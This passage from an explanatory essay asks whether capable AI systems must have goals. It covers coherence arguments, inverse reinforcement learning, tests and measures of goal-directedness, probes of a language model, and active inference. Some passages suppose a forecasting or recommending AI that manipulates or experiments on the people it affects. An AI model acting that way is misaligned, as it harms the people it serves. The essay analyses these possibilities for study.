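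Defending completeness requires an argument that gaps in preferences can leave someone worse off. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested one. Suppose someone has the egg and a dollar, and a trader offers the album in exchange for both. The owner has no preference between the two options and may accept. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and again the owner has no preference and may accept. They now have the egg but not the dollar, even though they never chose something they liked less than the alternative. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

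Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. The owner turned down the egg with the dollar, so they refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This violates none of their preferences, because they don't prefer the egg alone to the album.

The policy also works in general, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and that it knows which offers are coming and how it will respond to them. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy would make the agent act against its preferences only if it preferred B to C but had to avoid B because it preferred A to B. By transitivity, it would then also prefer A to C. Both remaining options would be worse than A, so an agent that saw this coming would have kept A. An agent that doesn't know what is coming may still lose out, but this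 could be due to its ignorance rather than its preferences.

The policy requires the agent to remember what it has refused, so an agent without that memory could still lose its dollar. But Thornley's reply seems to show that an agent can avoid dominated strategies without complete preferences. This is compatible with Shah's claim that every policy maximises some utility function, because Shah's function only has to fit what the agent does. Such a function exists for the owner of the egg too, although Thornley argues that no utility function fits what the owner prefers. An observer who sees the owner keep the album might wrongly infer that they prefer it to the egg.

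None of this implies that capable systems will lack preferences. The owner of the egg has many, and an AI with a few gaps in its preferences could still pursue the rest with great determination.

### A force towards coherence

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks Shah's argument proves less than people take from it. Coherence arguments don't exclude any behaviour, but they could still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. Grace also points out that a system has to be coherent given the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so finding a utility function that fits its behaviour isn't enough to show that it is coherent. She gives the example of two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably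 drive off once the couple agree.

In another of her examples, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for fewer hours than the $5 membership offered. Some utility function fits this behaviour perfectly, perhaps one that rewards agreeing to things. But if the program really has internal preferences for gym access and for money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, there is pressure to fix the inconsistency. The program may correct itself, its makers may correct it, or it may lose out to more consistent competitors.

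Grace expects such corrections to produce systems that resemble the old ones but are less conflicted. If a creature sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, it will more likely settle on twelve than come to want one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and push harder towards what it already wanted. So she thinks pressure towards coherence is also, on average, pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

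Grace is right that coherence arguments have some bearing on how AI will behave. However, she says that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. It evidently hasn't made humans coherent, since they still reliably violate the independence axiom in some well-known experiments. She also accepts that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a creature that has nothing like preferences, only a tendency to behave in certain ways. AI Impacts' summary page, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, also states that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness. The pressure Grace describes can turn weak goals into strong ones, but only in a system that already has some goals.

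The force would make the bank forecaster's probabilities consistent, but that wouldn't give it any preference about depositors. If the program gave a run a probability of 60% and *no* run a probability of 50%, and bet accordingly, it would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if there was a run and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if there wasn't. It would spend £1.10 and get back exactly £1 either way, so its makers have every reason to make its probabilities add up to 100%.

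It is also unclear what the inner preferences are. Ngo, in a comment on Grace's essay, compares utility to the "health points" in computer games, where characters die when their points run out. Health points have something to do with real health, and one could prove theorems about them. But a surgeon who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress, because the concept isn't defined for cells and tissues. Ngo thinks nobody yet knows what it means for a real system to maximise expected utility internally. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but the example of the quarrelling couple suggests that inner conflicts can be real before anyone can describe them precisely.

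### Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

The same problem arises in machine learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) tried to infer the reward from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour was the best possible for that reward. They found that many rewards fit even under this assumption. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. They added rules of thumb to choose among the candidates. One of these favours simple rewards that are zero in all but a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

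Real agents also make mistakes, which makes the problem much harder. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns rewards into policies and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. For example, someone who loses every game of chess may be a poor player who wants to win or a brilliant one who wants to lose.

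With most ambiguities of this sort, one can appeal to simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations are then about as simple as any explanation could be:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner outputs π regardless.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. (This is essentially Shah's construction.)
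- The agent gets −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward.

A sensible account of a human being is probably much longer, because it has to separate what people want from their many biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Every sensible account also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, with every reward reversed, in which the person is just as systematically bad at getting what they want.

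The barometer example also relied on an assumption of this kind. The forecasts ruled out a preference about the market only because we assumed the program knew what its forecasts would do in each town. Suppose it wants markets to close in the wet and open in the dry, but wrongly believes that umbrella markets work like fruit markets. Then it would print the same forecasts. More observations of its behaviour can't rule out every explanation of this sort, because we can always attribute another mistaken belief to the program.

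People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they didn't get these assumptions from observing behaviour alone. These assumptions work fairly well for neighbours and chess opponents, but it is much less clear that they suit a forecasting program, which may have no desires.

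## How to tell whether a system pursues a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a practical rule for when to credit something with beliefs and desires. We can predict what a thing will do from physics and how it is built, which he called the physical stance. We can also treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given certain beliefs and desires. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and thought we are justified in taking it when it helps us predict.

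*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case because describing it with a goal is about as simple as describing it without one. The case for the intentional stance is much stronger for a game-playing computer. AlphaGo, for example, contains a network that plays Go well even without searching ahead. Describing this network as wanting to win is much simpler than describing it mechanically, which would take a huge list of weights.

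Rohin Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two noughts and crosses programs to show a difficulty with judging by behaviour alone. Both play the same moves. One reads the rules and uses minimax, which searches all possible continuations for the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up each position in a giant table of moves. Intuitively, only the search program is trying to win. If someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses, the search program starts avoiding three in a row, while the table still gives the old moves.

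Such a table is feasible because noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions. Go has more positions than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a program that plays it well must use a more general method. But that program might still not adapt to a new rule.

The same question arises for two versions of the bank forecaster. Engineers train the *archive forecaster* once, on records from before any newspaper printed its figures. They retrain the *live forecaster* every month, on records that include what happened at banks after the newspaper printed the forecaster's figures.

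### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and considers two hypotheses. A device follows a rule that links inputs to outputs. An agent acts so as to achieve some goal, with occasional mistakes. Each hypothesis gives the observed behaviour a probability, averaged over many possible devices or many possible goals. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

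P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

This also compares how well the hypotheses compress the behaviour, since the ideal code for behaviour with probability p has length −log p. The average can give more weight to simpler devices and goals, so that a complicated goal made to fit the behaviour gains little.

One experiment applied this test to a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices chose a direction based on the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it, and each possible agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, −ln P (lower means more probable) was 18.0 for the device hypothesis and 37.5 for the agent hypothesis, so it was almost certainly a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the values were 18.2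 and 11.3, which made an agent more than 900 times as probable. The test still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, although an observer might say that the triangle wanted to avoid them.

This test can't tell Shah's two players apart, because they make the same moves. It can also mistake an accident for the pursuit of a goal. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock behaves as we would expect if it wanted to stop the water. They add that if a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is too short to compress.

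The archive forecaster prints high figures for failing banks, so it is clearly not an agent that wants calm depositors. But "it wants to be accurate" describes its outputs briefly and well, just as "it wants to win" describes AlphaGo's. If we described the live forecaster by a fixed rule for turning accounts into figures, we would have to replace the rule every month, while "it wants to be accurate" would cover every month. However, "it fits the latest records" also covers every month and doesn't mention a goal, so the live forecaster seems to be a borderline case, like the thermostat.

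### Changing what the outputs do

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would have had a different policy if its actions had affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would set different prices if its customers cared more about price and it knew this. A rock in a pipe wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent under this definition.

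Their main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and tries to go left or right. It gets where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so it goes right. The test then has three steps:

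1. Make the ice more slippery, so that the mouse slips the opposite way with probability 0.75. Its chance of cheese is now 0.3 if it tries to go right and 0.7 if it tries to go left. A mouse that wants cheese and has learned about the ice switches to left.
2. Make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.
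3. Make the mouse's choice have no effect at all. If it no longer responds to where the cheese is, it was responding because of what its choice could bring about.

Shah's search program passes this test. The lookup table fails it, and so does a thermostat, which would go on sending the same signals if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its design process* as an agent. They say the same of reinforcement learning, where training adapts to the effects of actions but the finished policy generally doesn't.

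In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, also titled *Discovering Agents*, a co-author applies this to a spinal reflex, which would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. The reflex inherits its agency from evolution, whereas a "proper agent" can adapt without being redesigned, retrained or re-evolved. This distinction matters for the argument about drives because a system that only inherited its goal-directedness won't find new ways to its goal when the old ones stop working. But a language model with fixed weights may still adapt, for example by changing its moves in a game after reading in the prompt that the controls are now reversed.

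If depositors had been twice as sensitive to printed forecasts, the archive forecaster would have been exactly the same, because nobody had printed a forecast when its records were made. So neither the program nor its training adapted to how forecasts affect depositors. But training would have produced a different program if the engineers had chosen a different loss, so the forecaster and its training together pass the test for one goal, a low loss on the archive.

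The live forecaster *would* have been different, since more sensitive depositors leave different records. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, a system that recommends online content. In 2021, Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, and others had proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the model is learned from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations also changes the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues think this can be interpreted as goal-directed influence on the user.

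For the live forecaster, this interpretation may go too far. Someone who redraws a map after each storm adapts to the coastline without trying to move it. The third step with the mouse suggests a way to tell the difference. If the newspaper stopped printing the figures, a forecaster that merely tracked depositors would still respond to how nervous they were, because nervous depositors cause runs anyway. A forecaster that chose its figures to keep them calm would have no reason to. Kenton and colleagues say that *only* a system that adapts can be trying to influence something, which makes failing their test stronger evidence than passing it. (Whether retraining on the effects of its own forecasts could teach a program to steer is a separate question.)

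The test can also be hard to apply to real objects. A commenter on LessWrong points out that someone first has to decide what counts as the system's policy, and which of the things that influence it represent its effects on the world. The author agrees that the method relies on such a division, but replies that one emerges naturally when the same situation repeats many times. The author also says the experiment is valuable mainly because people could run it in principle, which helps ground their thinking.

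### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to prediction but replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right, each equally often, and goes towards it 80% of the time. They first choose a utility function to test, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For every average utility the mouse could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent cheese-seekers of every level of skill, with no other habits. (The set also includes mice that avoid cheese.) Finally, they find the policy in this set that best predicts the real mouse and compare it with random guessing:

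MEG(π) = max E[ln π′(a) − ln(1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. π is the mouse's actual policy, a is the action it takes, n is the number of possible actions, and the maximum is over all policies π′ in the set. E is the average over what the mouse actually does. If there are several decisions, MEG adds the terms for each.

The best predictor of this mouse gives a probability of 0.8 to a move towards the cheese, because the mouse moves that way 80% of the time. The average log probability it gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing averages ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent failure is just as unlikely to be an accident.

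A system always scores zero for a utility it can't affect. Every policy then achieves the same average utility, so the most random policy that achieves it is to act completely at random. This is the only policy in the set, and it predicts the system's actions no better than random guessing.

Shah's construction makes any policy optimal for some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by letting researchers leave the system's own actions out of the utility. If the utility can depend on those actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score for goal-directedness. A language model's actions are the text it produces, so measuring its goal-directedness towards that text would not be very informative.

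The measure also gives lower scores for pursuing easier goals. In one experiment in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, a simulated agent had to reach the far corner of a windy grid without falling off a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal and 16.8 when three did, because more policies do well on an easier goal.

The archive forecaster shows how much the score depends on the circumstances. Suppose it prints only "danger" or "safe", nine banks in ten are sound, and it is right about every bank in the archive. On the archive, it scores 0.69 for accuracy, the maximum, and zero for keeping depositors calm, because it can't affect them. Then a newspaper prints its forecasts, and depositors trust them so much that "danger" always starts a run and "safe" always prevents one. Every forecast now comes true whatever the program prints. Its score for accuracy therefore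 falls to zero, and its score for calm rises to

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = 0.37

This score is higher than the mouse's score for cheese, although nobody has changed the program. The live forecaster would get the same scores, because training on records in which every forecast came true would not change it. Distinguishing the two requires a test like that of Kenton and colleagues, in which we consider what would have happened if depositors had reacted differently.

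MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They say that the choice of variables matters a great deal, that the measure covers only situations the system encounters, and that the score is best read as the amount of evidence those situations provide for a goal. The obvious next step with the forecaster would be to show it a hundred failing banks, because a program that wanted calm would print "safe" for all of them.

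### Looking inside a language model

In behavioural tests, a lack of skill can also look like a lack of interest. To separate the two, Everitt and colleagues (2025) judged language models against the best they could do given their abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Everitt's team found that goal-directedness measured this way differs from performance and generalises across tasks.

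Arghal and colleagues also looked inside a model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which is small by current standards at about 20 billion weights. The model received a grid as text, with its own position, the walls and a goal square, and moved one step at a time. It tried each of 300 random grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, ten times. On grids without obstacles all its moves were optimal, but in the densest mazes only 66.6% were. Rotating or mirroring the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. So the model wasn't just following a habit such as moving right, as the program that was supposed to learn to collect a coin did.

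The model handled subgoals well, always succeeding when it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal. But when the researchers removed the door and left the useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This seems more likely than a separate desire for keys, but the moves alone don't rule out such a desire.

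The researchers then trained probes, small networks that predict particular information from a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. One probe predicted what was in each square of the grid. It was right about 75% of the time before the model had written out any reasoning and about 60% afterwards. Even on the largest grids, it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, it also got the next five moves all correct 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

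When we infer goals from behaviour, we can make almost any goal fit by assuming that the agent has a mistaken belief. The maps help with this problem because they give separate evidence of what the model "believed". On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the map that the probe had read from its activations. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on this map, so in those cases the model may have acted sensibly on false beliefs.

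However, this evidence is fairly weak. Averaged over the grid sizes, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, so the decoded map fitted its behaviour slightly worse than the real grid did. The researchers suggest this is because they reduced a blurred map to a single position each for the model and the goal. Even an unrelated map would make some wrong moves look right, since there are only four directions and often more than one is optimal. The researchers could change the model's choices by altering its activations directly, but only if they altered all layers at once, so it isn't clear how the information decoded by the probes affects its moves.

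The probes also found maps and plans, which a system can have without wanting anything. The model's goal of reaching the goal square came from the prompt. Better probes might show in detail how the model pursued that goal, but they wouldn't show that it had a drive, which would be active without any request.

### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, such measurements show only how well a formal model fits a system, and the result depends on how the researcher defines goals and agents.

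One of their examples replaces the mouse's cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. A mouse that badly wants to enter the black hole then behaves like one that wanders at random. Another example has no cheese, so every strategy is equally good. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero here. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese.

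A defender can reply that a score of zero means the behaviour provides no evidence of a goal, even if no other behaviour could have provided any. The mouse may still want to enter the black hole, but to find out, we would have to put it somewhere it could escape.

Their point about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse may want this particular piece of cheese or any cheese, perhaps even cream cheese, and it may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. We can always add another condition to a goal, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit both versions. A defender can answer that experiments separate such goals one pair at a time, for example by replacing the cheese with cream cheese. No series of experiments will separate them all, but researchers rarely need that. For example, they need to know whether the bank forecaster wants accuracy or calm, but have little reason to test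 whether it wants calm only on certain days.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside systems will help identify their goals, because different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways. A mouse may also find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that probing can't work, since these probes used raw weights and the researchers accept that the failure may be due to the type of probe. Arghal and colleagues' probes, which used activations, did much better than chance at reading maps and plans, although not at identifying a goal.

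Kenton and colleagues also accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the researcher includes, and they compare choosing variables to choosing a frame of reference. But a measurement can be relative to a frame and still be objective, like a passenger's speed, which is zero relative to the train and 100 miles an hour relative to the track. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to these measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

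Their scepticism wouldn't support the argument that every intelligence has drives. If having a goal depends entirely on how an observer chooses to describe a system, then describing the forecaster as having a goal can't reveal a hidden push towards calm or panic. If having a goal involves more than that, anyone defending the argument needs evidence that the forecaster would change its figures to get a different result.

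## Active inference, where preferences are written as predictions

Active inference, a theory of the brain that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with many colleagues, treats predicting and wanting as a single process. It extends predictive processing, which holds that the brain constantly predicts the signals that will arrive from the senses and works to keep the errors small. Active inference adds that people act to make their predictions come true. On the boldest version, someone reaches for a glass of water because they predict that they are drinking it. If wanting is just a kind of predicting, any system that predicts well may already have all it needs to want something.

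### Changing the model or changing the world

Predictive processing theories usually describe the brain as a hierarchy in which higher areas predict the activity of lower ones, and the lower ones send back the difference between the prediction and what arrived. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) explains that the brain can remove this mismatch in two ways. It can revise the prediction to fit the world, which is perception, or change the world to fit the prediction, which is action. To raise an arm, for example, the brain predicts the sensations of an arm that is already up, and reflexes move the arm until the sensations match.

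Both ways reduce a quantity called variational free energy. Let o be an observation, such as feeling cold, and s the hidden state of the world behind it, such as being in the shade. A model gives each combination of the two a probability p, and q(s) is what the system currently believes about the state. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives the formula as

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

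The first term, the divergence, measures how far the current belief is from the one that Bayes' rule would give after the observation, and is zero if they match. The second term, the surprise, is high when the model gave the observation a low probability.

Suppose a lizard's model gives a probability of 0.8 to being on a sunny rock and 0.2 to being in the shade. The lizard expects to feel warm 90% of the time in the sun and 20% of the time in the shade. Now it feels cold. Its model gave this a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the surprise is −ln 0.24, or 1.43. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is in the sun is now one in three. If the lizard still put that chance at 80%, the divergence of its belief from the Bayesian one would add 0.46 to the surprise, for a free energy of 1.89.

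Correcting the belief removes the 0.46 but leaves the 1.43. The lizard can remove most of that only by changing what it feels, so it moves until it is warm. Its model gives warmth a probability of 0.76, so with an accurate belief its free energy falls to 0.27.

The surprise has the same formula as the bank forecaster's loss, so reducing that loss in training corresponds to changing the model. Nothing in the archive forecaster's training corresponds to the lizard's walk, because the runs in its records have already ended.

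### Expected free energy

Free energy applies to an observation that has already arrived. To choose between actions, an agent has to compare observations it hasn't made yet. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, trace the theory's way of doing this to a 2015 paper by Friston and others. The agent gives each action a an expected free energy,

G(a) = −Σ P(o | a) ln C(o) − I(a)

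and favours actions for which G is low. P(o | a) is the probability that the agent expects of observation o if it takes the action. C is the prior preference, a probability distribution over observations that serves as the agent's goal. I(a) is the expected information gain, or how much the agent expects the result to change its beliefs about the hidden state.

Suppose C gives warm a probability of 0.8 and cold 0.2. The lizard can lie on a familiar rock that is warm 90% of the time, or enter an unexplored burrow that is equally likely to be always warm or always cold. The preference term, Σ P(o | a) ln C(o), is

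- 0.9 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = −0.36 for the rock
- 0.5 ln 0.8 + 0.5 ln 0.2 = −0.92 for the burrow

so the lizard's preference favours the rock. If C were flat, with 0.5 for warm and 0.5 for cold, the term would be ln 0.5 = −0.69 for both, and only information gain could separate them.

The lizard has nothing to learn from the rock, since it already knows that clouds block the sun a tenth of the time. A single visit to the burrow settles which kind it is. This is a gain of ln 2, or 0.69, which is one bit. Subtracting it gives the following results:

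| Prior preference for warm | G for the rock | G for the burrow | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | Burrow |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.22 | Burrow |
| 0.99 | 0.47 | 1.61 | Rock |

The lizard gives up some warmth to find out about the burrow when its preference for warmth is 0.8, but it stays on the rock when the preference is 0.99. A more confident "prediction" of warmth therefore works like a stronger desire for it.

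Active inference also reverses ordinary planning, in which an agent works out how to reach a goal. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes a summary by Millidge and colleagues in which the agent assumes that it has reached the goal and infers which actions it most probably took.

### Curiosity without preferences

Curiosity looks very much like a drive here. The lizard inspects the burrow without being asked, even if it doesn't care about warmth. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) stress in *Curious Inferences* that the information term follows from the mathematics, without anyone adding it by hand, once an agent minimises free energy over a sequence of future observations. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) treat seeking information and seeking reward as separate drives.

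This kind of curiosity could have serious effects. A bank forecaster that chose its figures by minimising G, with flat preferences about what happens to depositors, might publish 5% one week and 90% the next to find out how they react. A system without preferences about the world may therefore still interfere with it in order to learn.

However, the drive comes from the rule for choosing actions, and a system can make inferences without that rule. The archive forecaster doesn't compare possible figures by how much it would learn from printing them, so it doesn't use I(a). *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes a related distinction between agents with preferences and agents without them, for which minimising free energy only fits the agent's model to the world. For example, someone judging which way a cloud of dots is moving in a laboratory may have no preference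 for left or right. If the forecaster's makers added a rule that rewarded informative outputs, it would have a reason to experiment on depositors, but that reason would come from the rule, not from its ability to forecast.

### The dark-room objection

If the brain's only aim is to avoid prediction errors, we might expect people to shut themselves in a dark, silent room, where almost nothing unexpected can happen. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

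Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the model. The signals in a dark room vary little, so their entropy H(s) is low. But the relevant quantity for an agent is H(s | m), the average surprise of those signals under its own model m. A person who expects light, company and regular meals finds the room very surprising, while animals that evolved to live in caves expect darkness.

The reply removes the objection rather easily. In the dialogue, the information theorist complains that if we can credit an agent with any model we like, the claim that it reduces surprise becomes true by definition. Friston accepts the tautology and compares it to natural selection, where organisms exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. Clark, the philosopher, also suspects that the account is "a little bit too accommodating", because it fits so many ways of living.

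Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem*. They point out, following the philosopher Colin Klein, that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, because it gets steadily worse until the person dies. Predicting hunger is different from being moved by it, so the reply that people would leave the room when they got hungry does not answer the objection.

Sun and Firestone also compare Friston's reply with an old dispute about behaviourism. B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement, and Noam Chomsky objected that children imitate the sounds of cars and aeroplanes although nobody rewards them. Skinner answered that such behaviour is self-reinforcing. Chomsky thought this was either false or so flexible that it explained nothing. They think the same of the claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict they won't stay there. We could equally say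 that people give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that predictions about oneself are biased towards good outcomes. During a famine, the body still expects adequate blood sugar, and this keeps the animal looking for food. They deny that the theory could fit any behaviour. They argue that once we specify an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations, the rest of its behaviour must follow from reducing long-term error, and we can test that. Seth and colleagues rely on curiosity instead, because leaving the room increases error for a while but improves later predictions.

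In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone (2020) imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a thermostat and a drip that supplies everything the body needs. Most people would still want to leave. Defenders of the theory can reply that people also make optimistic predictions about friends and hikes, but then what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants. A feast is an optimistic prediction for most people, while an ascetic might hope for a day alone. Sun and Firestone also point out that people can predict things they don't want. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may ask friends to watch them. If predictions fulfilled themselves, this person would drink more, and the friends, now expecting it too, would help them do so.

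Curiosity doesn't solve the problem either, because it gets an agent out of the room only while there is something to learn outside. With a flat C, every observation counts the same, so once the agent knows its surroundings, a garden scores no better than the room. Yet people replay songs they know by heart, and, as Sun and Firestone note, a dying patient may take a long-postponed trip despite having little time left to use anything learned on it. To explain such behaviour, the theory needs a C that isn't flat. It can then explain the drinker too, because P can make a drunken evening likely while C gives it a low value. But if the theory relies on C to explain these cases, we need to know whether C is really a prediction.

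### Beliefs or renamed desires

Van de Cruys and colleagues see "no essential difference" between desires and predictions. They think the two differ in precision, the confidence that the brain gives to a prediction relative to the evidence. A very precise prediction resists revision, so the body acts to make it true, while the brain revises a less precise one to fit the evidence. They give the example of a child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics. At first this works as a goal, but when she finds that she isn't so good, she revises it and it becomes more like a belief.

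Klein doubts that one kind of state can serve as both a prediction and a desire. In his 2020 letter *Predictive Processing*, he describes the theory as having "no desires, no drives, no reward signals". Suppose "I drink water when I'm thirsty" is a prediction that makes people drink. It has to resist ordinary evidence, or someone who had gone thirsty for a day would conclude that they don't drink when thirsty. But it must stop making them drink if the water is contaminated, or if they are fasting or on hunger strike. One could add an exception for each case, but the list would never end. It seems simpler to say that the person's beliefs about thirst stay the same and their desire for this water disappears.

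Yon and colleagues raise a different difficulty. Precision is zero-sum, so giving a prediction more weight leaves less for the evidence against it. Someone reaching for a mug has to register that their hand is still by their side while wanting it to be on the mug. A single precise prediction that the hand is on the mug would stop the brain from noticing where the hand is. Yet people notice when something knocks their arm off course and correct the movement. Yon and colleagues also mention that people with drug addictions can feel strongly compelled to take a substance they expect to find unrewarding.

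Junker and colleagues argue that people in these disputes confuse two theories. One has only predictions, some of which are optimistic and resist revision. The other uses expected free energy and has separate tables of numbers. Table A gives the observations to expect in each state, table B gives the ways that actions change states, and table C gives the preferred observations. They imagine an agent that prefers red but lives in a world where everything is blue. As it explores, it learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. Its belief and its desire are therefore distinct, as the Humean theory of motivation requires. Smith and colleagues similarly conclude that models of decisions contain desires, although models of muscle control need not.

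One reply to this is that C is still a belief, because the theory's textbook describes a preference as a belief about what the agent will do and encounter. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" is a technical term for any probability distribution, whatever it is used for. Another reply is to let the agent learn C from experience, as it learns A and B. Sajid and others did this in 2021, and their simulated agent came to prefer whatever it met most often. Where it ran into obstacles more often than it reached the goal, it learned to seek out the obstacles. This is a good reason to think that preferences need their own rules of revision.

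Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld defend the single-state view in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (2024). They argue that the brain prioritizes certain predictions, which they call first priors. That may well describe how brains work, but a prediction that the brain protects from evidence and uses to direct action functions as a desire.

The mathematics of expected free energy supports Junker and colleagues, because we can write *any* preferences over observations as a probability distribution. If U(o) is the utility of an observation, the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, with its temperature set to 1, gives

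C(o) = exp(U(o)) / Σ exp(U(o′))

where the sum runs over all observations o′. Then ln C(o) is U(o) minus a constant, and the preference term ranks actions exactly as expected utility does. Our lizard's 0.8 for warm and 0.2 for cold amount to a utility that is ln 4, or 1.39, higher for warm.

Although preferences can easily be written as probabilities, not every probability is a preference. A weather forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance and dry weather 20% has the same numbers as the lizard. Those numbers would represent a desire for rain only if someone put them in the place of C and used them to choose actions. The same is true of the bank forecaster's 60% chance of a run.

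### A principle that also covers birch trees

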